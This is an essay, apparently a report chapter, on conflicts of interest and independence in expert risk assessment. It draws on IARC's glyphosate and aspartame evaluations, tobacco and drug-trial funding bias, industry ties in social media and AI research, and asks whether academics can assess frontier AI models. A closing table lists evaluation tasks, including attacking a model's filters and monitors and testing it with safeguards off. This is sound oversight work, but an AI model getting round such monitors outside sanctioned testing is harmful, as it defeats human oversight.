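OpenAI's Critical grade for Astra is also a hazard finding, because it concerns only what the model can do. The likelihood that anyone will suffer an attack depends on who can use the model and how well the safeguards hold. A panel could therefore be right about the model's capabilities while knowing little about the likelihood of an attack.

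### The best qualified or the most impartial

In 2002 Lorenzo Tomatis, who had founded IARC's evaluation programme, and James Huff, a US government toxicologist who had once run it, accused the agency of being too close to industry. They complained that scientists with company ties sat on working groups, sometimes without disclosing those ties, and that the groups had become too willing to downgrade chemicals on the theory that the tumours seen in rats could not happen in people. IARC had used that reasoning in 2000 to move DEHP, a plastic softener, from Group 2B to Group 3, but moved it back in 2011. The reversal shows that the theory was less secure than the working group had thought, though not that industry influenced the first decision.

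A 2003 Lancet editorial warned that it "only needs the perception, let alone the reality" of financial conflicts to destroy IARC's credibility. Cogliano, who took over the monographs programme that year, quotes this line in *Protecting the Scientific Integrity of the IARC Monographs* and describes the problem as a choice between evaluations by the most qualified experts and evaluations whose impartiality is beyond question. As companies pay for more of the research, fewer people are both highly qualified and clearly impartial. Including experts with financial ties erodes confidence in the evaluation, but leaving out prominent experts can make the science look weaker.

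Organisations have tried several remedies. The weakest is disclosure alone, since the same people still write the verdict and readers have to guess how much to discount it. A panel can also balance conflicted members with others who have no stake or an opposing one, which is roughly how the IPCC justifies having authors from both Greenpeace and Saudi Aramco. One expert described this approach to Cogliano as "get all the experts together and let them fight it out". It works tolerably if both sides are equally well represented, but the result may be a bargain between interests rather than a judgement of the evidence. Excluding conflicted experts avoids this but loses their knowledge. Recusal is a middle option, in which the expert stays in the room but takes no part in the decision.

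IARC excludes experts with conflicts of interest by default, but it can make an exception and recuse them from parts of the work instead. The staff first look for a comparable expert without a conflict. If they find none, they may bring in the original candidate as an Invited Specialist, a category IARC created in response to the criticism. Invited Specialists can answer questions, join discussions, comment on drafts and write about how people come into contact with the chemical. IARC (2019) bars them from chairing, voting, and drafting any text that describes or interprets cancer data.

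The agency relies on candidates to disclose their own interests. They must declare jobs, consulting and research support from the past four years, any they expect in future, and their current shares and patents. Cogliano recommends asking factual questions, such as whether someone has testified about the chemical in court, because asking experts whether money might influence them encourages them to say it doesn't. One paid witness told him, "I'll get paid no matter which side wins". He also reproduces a letter from a consultant whom the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approached about a conference. The consultant offered to use the conference to get the EPA to lower its estimate of how much fish people eat, from 30 grams a day to between 1 and 3, which would make a polluted site look safer. Revising the estimate would cost the client about $15,000.

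IARC has added an outside check, in which members also complete The Lancet Oncology's conflict form. The journal's editor reviews the forms independently and reports any conflicts beside the published summary of the meeting. Observers may attend, but IARC guidelines updated in March 2026 bar them from sitting with the experts even at lunch, buying them a drink, or speaking while the group is deciding its verdict. Cases listed by Cogliano help explain why the rules are so strict. Interested organisations sent staff to Lyon, where IARC is based, to follow a meeting and communicate through an observer or an Invited Specialist.

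An AI panel could admit company engineers as specialists, as IARC does with experts who have conflicts of interest. They could explain how hard the testers had pushed a model, or which test questions had leaked into its training, but would have no part in deciding the grade. This might work less well than at IARC, which needs few specialists because universities and public institutes usually employ people with comparable expertise. If nearly everyone who understands a new model works for its maker, the panel would get most of its knowledge from specialists, and denying them a vote would do much less to limit their influence.

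### Why IARC and the regulators disagree about glyphosate

Glyphosate is the world's most widely used herbicide and the active ingredient in Roundup, which Monsanto developed. In March 2015, a working group of 17 experts put it in Group 2A. They found limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in humans, sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in animals, and strong evidence that it can damage DNA and cause oxidative stress in cells. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to be a cancer hazard. In 2016 the EPA judged it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its assessments.

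The difference between hazard and risk explains only part of this disagreement. The EPA focused largely on realistic doses, but the European Chemicals Agency assesses hazard, as IARC does, and still disagrees with IARC. Henderson reports in *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* that the European agency reviewed a newer study suggesting harm at low doses and stood by its 2022 decision not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen.

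Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, compared the two bodies' evidence on DNA damage, test by test. For pure glyphosate, 1 of 52 company tests was positive, against 35 of 52 published ones. For the products people actually spray, the figures were none of 43 and 49 of 65. He gives three reasons for the disagreement:

- The EPA relied mostly on unpublished studies that companies had commissioned, 99% of which were negative. IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70% of which were positive.
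- The EPA looked mainly at pure glyphosate, while IARC also gave weight to commercial mixtures, whose other ingredients help glyphosate enter cells and can be toxic themselves.
- The EPA considered what the general public gets from food, while IARC included people with much heavier exposure, such as farm workers with leaking backpack sprayers.

Benbrook concedes that if IARC had limited its assessment as the regulators did, it would probably not have chosen Group 2A.

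Part of the gap between 1 in 52 and 35 in 52 exists because companies and academics ran different tests. Of the company tests, 23 used a cheap bacterial method that came out negative for pure glyphosate every time, including the four times that academics tried it. More than half of the published tests looked for direct damage to DNA, and 23 of those 27 were positive, but companies ran only two such tests. Without these two kinds of test, 1 of 27 company tests and 12 of 21 published ones were positive, so a large gap remains. Some of it may come from how scientists report results. Benbrook notes that scientists in company studies sometimes call a positive result negative because the dose was high enough to poison the cells, which can be a fair reading. Academics may not bother to publish a test that found nothing.

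The totals also overstate how much relevant evidence the EPA ignored. It cited only 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables, but it cited 40 of the 54 tests on mammals or their cells, which toxicologists generally consider more informative about people.

Benbrook has an interest of his own, because he has been an expert witness since September 2016 for people suing over glyphosate and lymphoma. A foundation grant supported his paper, and he states that the lawyers had no role in it. He took his counts from tables that both agencies had published, so anyone can redo them.

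The regulators mainly complain that IARC left out valid studies. IARC considers only publicly available evidence, so its group couldn't use three mouse studies and two rat studies that European assessors apparently had. Companies run such experiments to standard protocols and give regulators detailed data, often more than a journal would print. If the aim is to find out whether glyphosate causes cancer, it seems perverse to ignore a sound experiment because it wasn't published. IARC's defenders reply that nobody outside the regulator can check a confidential study. They add that some of the unpublished mouse studies also showed rising tumour rates at higher doses, which the European assessors had dismissed.

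IARC's rule better meets Buterin's test of public verification, but the regulators' rule takes in more evidence, so neither is clearly better for every subject. In AI, companies hold most of the test results, so a panel that followed IARC's rule might have almost nothing to say about a new model.

The dispute remains open, as PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) reported on 5 December. In November 2026 the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS) posted draft reviews of the human and animal studies on glyphosate. NIEHS said the US health department had requested the reviews. The department's secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has long argued that glyphosate is dangerous. The reviewers found a positive association with blood cancers but wrote that "chance cannot be reasonably ruled out".

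Gillam's *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (2026) presented this as a challenge to the EPA. Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) pointed out that the two best human studies showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The reviewers' wording is very close to IARC's definition of limited evidence, so each side could find support in it. The team originally planned to grade the strength of the evidence but dropped that step, according to NIEHS's *Protocol Development*. The EPA told reporters that it would treat the reviews like any other study, according to Inland News Today's *Federal scientists flag new cancer concerns with common herbicide* (2026).

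### The retracted safety review

For years, defenders of glyphosate cited a 2000 review that concluded Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Its named authors were Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of Utrecht University and Ian Munro of a Canadian consultancy. In 2017, a lawsuit revealed an internal Monsanto email about a different paper. Its writer suggested saving money by having Monsanto write the paper while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way.

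Other researchers kept citing the review, which has 614 citations, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). The journal acted only after two scholars, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, asked it to in July 2025. Its editor, Martin van den Berg, said nobody had complained to him directly before. He retracted the review late that year, citing "serious ethical concerns" about the authors' independence, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). He also faulted the authors for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies when others existed, and said Monsanto may have paid them without their disclosing it (Nestle, 2026).

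Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replies that the acknowledgements properly credited Monsanto's scientists. Williams's college said in 2017 that it had found no evidence that he broke its rule against ghostwriting. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, a group that includes professors and private consultants, want the journal to reverse the retraction, as they argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. The case against the review mostly concerns who wrote it and which studies they left out, so it is weak evidence about glyphosate itself but much better evidence about the reliability of academic titles. Two of the three names on the review were listed with a medical school or a university, and readers who judged it by those names were misled about who had done the work. IARC's conflict checks would not have caught this, because they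 cover the people at its meetings and not the ghostwriters of the papers those people review.

### Complaints against IARC's own experts

Critics have also faulted two scientists at the glyphosate meeting. One was Christopher Portier, a former US government health scientist who attended as an Invited Specialist. He had no vote because he worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. Soon after the verdict he began paid work for lawyers suing Monsanto, and he publicly attacked the European regulators' assessment. Candidates are asked to declare work they expect to do on IARC's forms, but they can't declare an offer that hasn't been made. A ban on related paid work for a year or two after a meeting would deal with that problem, but it would also make unpaid experts harder to recruit.

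Aaron Blair, a retired epidemiologist from the US National Cancer Institute, chaired IARC's meeting on glyphosate. Reuters reported in 2017 that he had known of unpublished results from a government-funded study of more than 50,000 people who apply pesticides, which showed no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Blair testified that the results would have changed IARC's analysis. The researchers published them later that year. Blair had no obvious financial reason to hold them back, and IARC's rules would have barred the group from using them. The complaint is really about the rule that evidence must be public, which in this case excluded independent research as well as company studies. Postponing the meeting until the results were published might have avoided the problem.

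### Is IARC biased against industry?

In May 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, published *IARC'S PRECAUTIONARY SCIENCE*, a long attack on IARC by the lawyer Schachtman. He argues that IARC shuts out anyone with industry ties but admits people with ties to environmental groups, litigation and the Collegium Ramazzini, a society of scientists he considers too precautionary. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, similarly objects that IARC limits experts from outside academia and research institutes to observer status.

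Portier's case partly contradicts Schachtman, since IARC did treat a job with an environmental group as a conflict. Schachtman's point about secrecy is stronger. IARC doesn't publish its working groups' drafts or votes, and nobody outside reviews a monograph before publication. The IPCC does publish its drafts. In its observer rules, IARC justifies privacy by the need for "free and frank discussion". That is a reasonable ground for closing the meeting, but not for withholding the drafts afterwards. IARC's own advisers, in their *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019), urged it to make its processes fully transparent.

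Pearce and colleagues responded to earlier accusations of bias in a 2015 paper signed by more than a hundred scientists. Of the 970 agents IARC had evaluated since 1971, they found 12% in Group 1, 7% in Group 2A, 29% in Group 2B and 52% in Group 3. They argued that a process heavily biased towards finding carcinogens would not have left more than half of its agents unclassified.

That doesn't follow, because nobody can tell whether 12% is too high or too low without knowing how many of the agents really cause cancer. If unbiased panels would have put 70% in Group 3, 52% would be a sign of severe bias. Group 3 also mostly holds agents with too little evidence either way, so being placed there doesn't mean an agent was found safe. Of the agents on which IARC did take a position, it classified 466 as at least possibly carcinogenic and one as probably not carcinogenic.

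That lopsided count doesn't prove bias either, since a fair process could also produce it. *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests* (Infante, 2018) notes that IARC selects agents because there is already some evidence against them, so a high share of positive verdicts is expected. Showing that something never causes cancer is also far harder than showing that it can.

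Pearce and colleagues make a better argument when they note that no working group has ever reversed another's Group 1 verdict, although IARC recently reviewed them all. This suggests that the top category is sound, but it is weak evidence about Groups 2A and 2B, where most of the disputes arise. A more direct test would give the same evidence to panels with different members and compare their verdicts. It also matters that many of the defence's signatories had served on working groups, and that Blair, the second author, chaired the glyphosate meeting weeks after the paper came out. Huff also signed, thirteen years after accusing IARC of being too close to industry.

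### Aspartame and the two WHO committees

The WHO let two assessments of glyphosate come out more than a year apart. IARC announced its hazard assessment in March 2015, and in May 2016 a joint WHO and UN food agency panel on pesticide residues concluded that glyphosate in food was unlikely to pose a cancer risk. Many people took the second statement as a correction of the first, although IARC had assessed whether glyphosate can cause cancer and the joint panel had assessed the risk from residues in food.

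The WHO handled the sweetener aspartame differently. On 14 July 2023, IARC and the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives published their findings together, so readers could learn about the possible cancer hazard and how much aspartame the WHO considered safe. IARC classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic" (Group 2B), on limited evidence of a link with liver cancer. The food additives committee found the human evidence unconvincing and kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A 70-kilogram adult would have to drink roughly 9 to 14 cans of diet soda a day to exceed that.

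The argument over conflicts continued after IARC and its sister committee on food additives published together. The campaign group US Right to Know said that several committee members had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute, a research body funded by food companies. Critics therefore accused IARC of being hostile to industry and the committee of being too close to it, but readers who distrusted one body could at least compare its findings with the other's.

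An AI body could divide the work in the same way, with one panel judging what a model can do and another estimating the likelihood of harm.

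## Does industry money change what academics study and conclude?

IARC can stop experts with conflicts of interest from voting, but those who vote still rely on studies that others conducted and funded. Companies can influence those studies in four ways. They can get academics to alter their findings, pay for work on topics that suit the industry, support researchers whose methods already favour the industry, or control the data and computing power that researchers need. Altering findings is misconduct, but the other three can bias a whole field without anyone breaking a rule.

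### Altered findings and convenient topics

The best-documented cases involve tobacco, because lawsuits forced the industry to release millions of internal documents. According to *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review*, Philip Morris executives commissioned consultants to write reviews about second-hand smoke and the health of mothers and infants. One author first concluded that second-hand smoke was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death syndrome, but the executives persuaded him to write that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the industry funding, but not how much the company had shaped the article.

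Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes a bolder case. A law firm working for the industry managed a study of Japanese couples, which the companies wanted to use against evidence that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. An industry consultant published it in 1995 as the sole author. One of the Japanese researchers, who hadn't known about the publication, still had the original data and showed ten years later that the full data changed the conclusion.

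The industry also paid for research on other subjects. Three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, and outside scientists reviewed many of its grants. Of the projects that passed this review, 70% examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Law firms acting for the industry paid for work on genes, stress and low-protein diets as possible explanations for smokers' illnesses. Much of this research may have been sound. The harm came from studies of smoke that were never done, which a reviewer could not detect by checking the methods of each paper.

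### How honest researchers can produce a biased literature

A company can also bias a field by choosing whom to support. Suppose that 60 researchers test AI models, all of which have a serious flaw. Half of the researchers use a slow test that finds the flaw 80% of the time, and half use a quick test that finds it 20% of the time. All of them believe in their method and report what they find. If each publishes one paper a year, 24 papers using the slow test and 6 using the quick test will report the flaw, which is half of the year's 60 papers.

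Now a company gives grants to 15 of the quick testers, which lets each of them publish three papers a year. The quick testers now publish 60 papers, 12 of which report the flaw. The slow testers still publish 30, 24 of which report it. The share of papers reporting the flaw has fallen from 50% to 40%.

Productive researchers also train more students. If the next 60 researchers learn the two methods in proportion to the papers published with each, 40 will use the quick test and 20 the slow one. If the company again funds half of the quick testers, only 32 of that year's 100 papers will report the flaw, even though nobody has changed their mind or hidden a result.

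*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this effect industrial selection, and its main example is a group of heart drugs. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the quick method, and the researchers who used it published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. When one of these researchers noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. The quick method eventually became standard even among researchers without industry money.

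In 1989 a randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps many more. Several industry-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, so it's hard to argue that the money had corrupted them. Morganroth had also held his views before the companies hired him.

Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers testing a drug. Patients recovered 45% of the time with the drug and 50% of the time without it. When a company funded the researchers whose methods made the drug look better, the group became less likely to conclude that no treatment was the better option. This happened only if the researchers used different methods to begin with. Researchers studying frontier AI do use different methods, since there is no settled way to test for most of the dangers. But the simulation doesn't show how often selective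 funding has this effect in practice.

### Influence without payment

A company that controls the data can influence research without paying anybody. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected voters. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

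The team had registered its analyses in advance to guard against hiding unwelcome results. But during the study, Meta had 63 temporary measures in place against harmful content, so the academics were studying platforms with less of it than usual. Meta may well have had good reasons to introduce the measures before an election, but the journals' reviewers and editors didn't know about them when they judged the work.

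### How large is the effect?

For *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Barnes and Bero collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated each review's quality without knowing who wrote it. Of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After Barnes and Bero controlled for quality, peer review, topic and year, industry ties were the only factor associated with that conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4.

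BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) mistakenly reported an odds ratio as "88 times more likely". An odds ratio compares odds, here 29 to 2 for reviews tied to the industry against 10 to 65 for the others, before any adjustment. Of the tied reviews, 94% found no harm, compared with 13% of the others, so the tied ones were about seven times as likely to do so. The odds ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two tied reviews concluded otherwise.

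Barnes and Bero couldn't tell whether the money had changed the authors' minds or the companies had picked authors who already agreed with them. The difference matters for judging the authors, but less for a panel that has to read the reviews, since it faces the same 29 reassuring papers either way.

Tobacco is an extreme case, and drug trials probably give a more typical estimate. Lundh and colleagues' 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled the results of 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

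The sponsored studies were no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. The review found too little evidence to say whether sponsors also play down side effects. It also couldn't rule out the innocent explanation that companies pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work.

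*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed that objection by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs in the same combinations. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and funded 14 trials against its rival Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

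Most of this gap arose because unfavourable trials went unpublished. It shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials before running them. Other transparency rules changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. Still, it is encouraging that the bias fell without a ban on company funding. An AI panel could likewise give more weight to tests registered in advance.

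Checking who funded a study isn't enough, because researchers can have their own ties to industry. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reported on a study in which more than half of the lead investigators of drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Those ties were associated with positive results, even after the study's researchers accounted for who had funded each trial.

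How much of this influence reaches an assessment body depends on which studies it reads. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) searched 2,046 studies behind IARC's evaluations of benzene, cobalt and aspartame for disclosed ties to industry. Between 4% and 8% of the studies disclosed industry funding. The share with any disclosed industry tie, including funding, was 7% for cobalt, 14% for aspartame and 15% for benzene.

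Those figures are low compared with the EPA's evidence on glyphosate, most of which came from companies. But DeBono and colleagues counted only what authors chose to disclose, and didn't measure how many disclosures their tool missed or test whether the industry-funded studies reached different conclusions. They argue that a few such studies can still create enough doubt to lower a classification. That is plausible, since IARC's categories depend on whether evidence counts as "sufficient" or only "limited", but their data can't confirm it.

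### Social media research

Research on social media is the closest comparison for AI. In both fields, companies own the product, hold most of the data on it, and fund or employ many of the people who study it. Some of the companies are the same. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their staff. They counted only ties recent enough to fall under the journals' disclosure rules, which go back three to five years.

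The study found industry ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers contained any sign of one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

Most of the 1,210 authors had no detectable tie. A tenth of them accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration, and this group tended to be prominent. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie, as did about a third of the academics who edited the papers. None of the published papers disclosed an editor's tie.

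Papers with industry ties drew about twice as much attention as the others, counting academic citations, news stories and policy documents. Ties were also unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. The remedy for careless sharing is to educate users, but a company may have to change its product if the platform's design spreads falsehoods.

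The 49% figure could include authors who received no industry money, because collaboration was the most common kind of tie and one joint paper with a Google employee was enough to count. But the public records also missed a lot of funding. When the team checked editors' CVs, only 14% of their company-funded years appeared in the public data.

The study also can't establish cause. Companies may seek out scientists who are already prominent, or their support may make scientists prominent. Papers with industry ties may attract attention because they have better data. Researchers who model how networks behave may need less help from companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues didn't test whether papers with industry ties reached conclusions more favourable to industry, and they haven't released their data because it would identify individuals. They disclose that two of them belong to a University of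 Washington centre that has taken funding and cloud credits from Microsoft.

AI differs from social media in ways that could make the problem better or worse. Academics can download some capable AI models and test them without permission, which they can't do with Facebook. But AI researchers depend on companies for computing power. Several AI companies also openly warn that their products could be dangerous, which Meta rarely did about its platforms.

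### Company money in AI research

The best data on funding in AI research come from *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit funders supported about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022. But 12% of industry-funded papers became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

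So companies directly fund a fairly small share of the research, but an influential one. The data stop in 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared, and leave out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The citation gap could also reflect larger experiments rather than favouritism, and the study didn't examine what the papers concluded.

Counting authors' ties gives a much higher figure than counting the funders of papers. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study that found 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. That study is more relevant to an assessment body, because such bodies choose people rather than papers.

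Company support for academics takes several forms:

- **Grants:** In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million for outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, including $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. The company chose the topic. A programme like this would be an unlikely place to seek money for a study of whether anyone should build such systems.
- **Computing power:** The US government's pilot of a national AI research resource, launched in 2024, relied partly on cloud credits and other support from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. An academic can therefore hold a public grant and still depend on a company.
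- **Dual posts:** Geoffrey Hinton worked for both the University of Toronto and Google for a decade. He left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He added that Google had acted responsibly.
- **Equity:** Percy Liang, the founding director of a Stanford centre that scores AI developers on transparency, also co-founded Together AI, a company that sells computing power and access to models. Nothing suggests that this has affected the scores, but it is the sort of interest that IARC would ask about.

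Companies also sponsor reference works that governments use. Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of AI statistics, has had support from Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark co-directed its steering committee for several years. The Index names its supporters and describes its data as unbiased and rigorously vetted. Readers can check many of its figures, but gaps in what it collects are harder to notice.

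A sponsor's role is sometimes less visible. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, which more than 60 mathematicians had helped write. Epoch didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded the test and had access to most of the problems until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that it should have negotiated harder for openness, and that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. No evidence emerged that OpenAI broke that agreement, but people who trusted the test because academics had written it would have wanted to know about OpenAI's role.

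Little direct evidence shows whether company money changes the conclusions of AI safety research. Nobody seems to have studied this research the way Barnes and Bero studied research on passive smoking, or compared funded and unfunded tests of the same model, as Oostrom did for drugs.

Such a study would also be harder to interpret. Tobacco companies plainly wanted research to show that smoke was harmless. An AI company might benefit from a finding that its model is safe, but a finding that the model is alarmingly capable can impress investors, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors. The effect of company money on topics may therefore be easier to measure than its effect on conclusions. Researchers could count how many funded papers are about making a model safer and how many are about whether the company should have released it.

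Universities cannot easily refuse company support. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that data, computing power and talent have moved to private laboratories, and that universities should stop competing with them at the frontier. They want academics to judge the quality of research instead and act as a counterweight to private interests. This is a sensible division of labour, but it makes independence more important, because an academic whose main job is to judge the companies' work has more to lose from taking their money.

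### Foundations and governments

Philanthropic money deserves the same scrutiny, particularly because a few people provide so much of the funding for AI safety. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in late 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came through Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. 80,000 Hours has also received money from Open Philanthropy.

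These donors have ties to AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, led that round. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. At the time he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, where he now works.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties when it announced the OpenAI grant. It also said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the money, because it hoped to influence how OpenAI handled safety. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle. This removes much of his personal financial interest, but if the shares fund grants, researchers who receive those grants will have a stake in Anthropic's success.

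There is no good evidence that these donors have altered anyone's findings. The more realistic worry is that they influence who gets funded. A foundation that believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe will fund researchers who take that possibility seriously, who will then publish more and train more students. Researchers who worry more about discrimination or lost jobs have to find funding elsewhere.

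Recipients often reply that when they began, few other funders would pay for the work. That is to the donors' credit, but it also means a researcher who disappoints the main donor has few alternatives. Open Philanthropy has made some effort to hear from people who disagree with it. In 2023 it held an essay contest for work that might change its views on AI, and gave both top prizes to essays that challenged common arguments for alarm.

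Governments steer research too. Wired reported that in 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology dropped "AI safety" from the skills it expected of scientists working with its AI safety institute, and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". That April the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, stopped funding work to combat misinformation. Academics who rely on public grants to avoid company money may therefore still find that their funder has an interest in the answer and won't support work on some subjects.

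Public money can make industrial selection worse. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a public agency that funded the most productive researchers rewarded those whom industry had already made productive, and pushed the community further from the truth. The agency did better when it ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. Real agencies might struggle to do this in AI, where many of the strongest applicants have worked with companies.

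An assessment body has an easier task, because it needs only a few dozen people. If AI research resembles social media research, most of the best-known researchers will have company ties, but many less prominent ones will have none. The body could recruit from the less prominent group and check candidates' CVs for the past five years instead of relying on the disclosures in their papers. It would lose some prestige, and perhaps some knowledge of how the companies work.

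## Can academics assess models that companies control?

A panel that avoids researchers with company ties loses some of their knowledge of frontier models. How much this matters depends on how much of that knowledge only companies have, and on what the panel has to do.

### Models, computing power and people

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, part of a series that Google and OpenAI have supported. Universities produced one alone and five jointly with companies. Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, so the count omits many small university models, but frontier norms don't concern those. Developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest models.

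Computing power is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that industry's share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, though their data cover only 10–20% of total capacity. The largest machine they found, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four such chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget to rent more.

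Academics still publish a great deal. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) found no strong link between the computing power behind a paper and whether its authors worked in academia or industry. But the study covered published research, so it missed the companies' largest unpublished projects and academics who gave up for lack of chips.

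In the survey of US and Canadian universities that Stanford HAI uses, 153 of 219 new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020 (70%), 280 of 362 in 2022 (77%) and 288 of 442 in 2024 (65%). These totals leave out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work. Including them lowers the 2024 share to just under 63%. The often-quoted figure of 70%, which *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) repeats from an earlier paper, was right for 2020 but is now slightly too high.

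The number of new AI PhDs staying in academia rose from 79 to 145 between 2022 and 2024. That increase accounts for 66 of the 80 additional graduates in Stanford HAI's chart, although Stanford HAI says all of the growth went to academia. Universities are therefore not running out of AI researchers. But the figures count only first jobs in two countries, and very few of these new academics will have helped to train a frontier model.

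### What each task requires

People who disagree about whether academics are qualified to set risk norms often have different parts of the work in mind.

| Task | What it requires | Is published evidence enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms and thresholds | Knowledge of the harm, and a mandate to settle questions of value | Mostly |
| Designing tests | Expertise in the subject, and practice at getting models to do their best | Partly |
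| Running tests | The model, ideally with its safeguards off, and enough time | Not for unreleased models |
| Judging safeguards | The filters and monitors, and permission to attack them | Rarely |
| Verifying company claims | Internal test results, details of training, and a copy of the model that doesn't change | No |

Security researchers, epidemiologists and economists can do most of the first task with published material. Their main disadvantage is in forecasting, because a panel that doesn't know which abilities are emerging may spend a year working on a threshold for the wrong harm.

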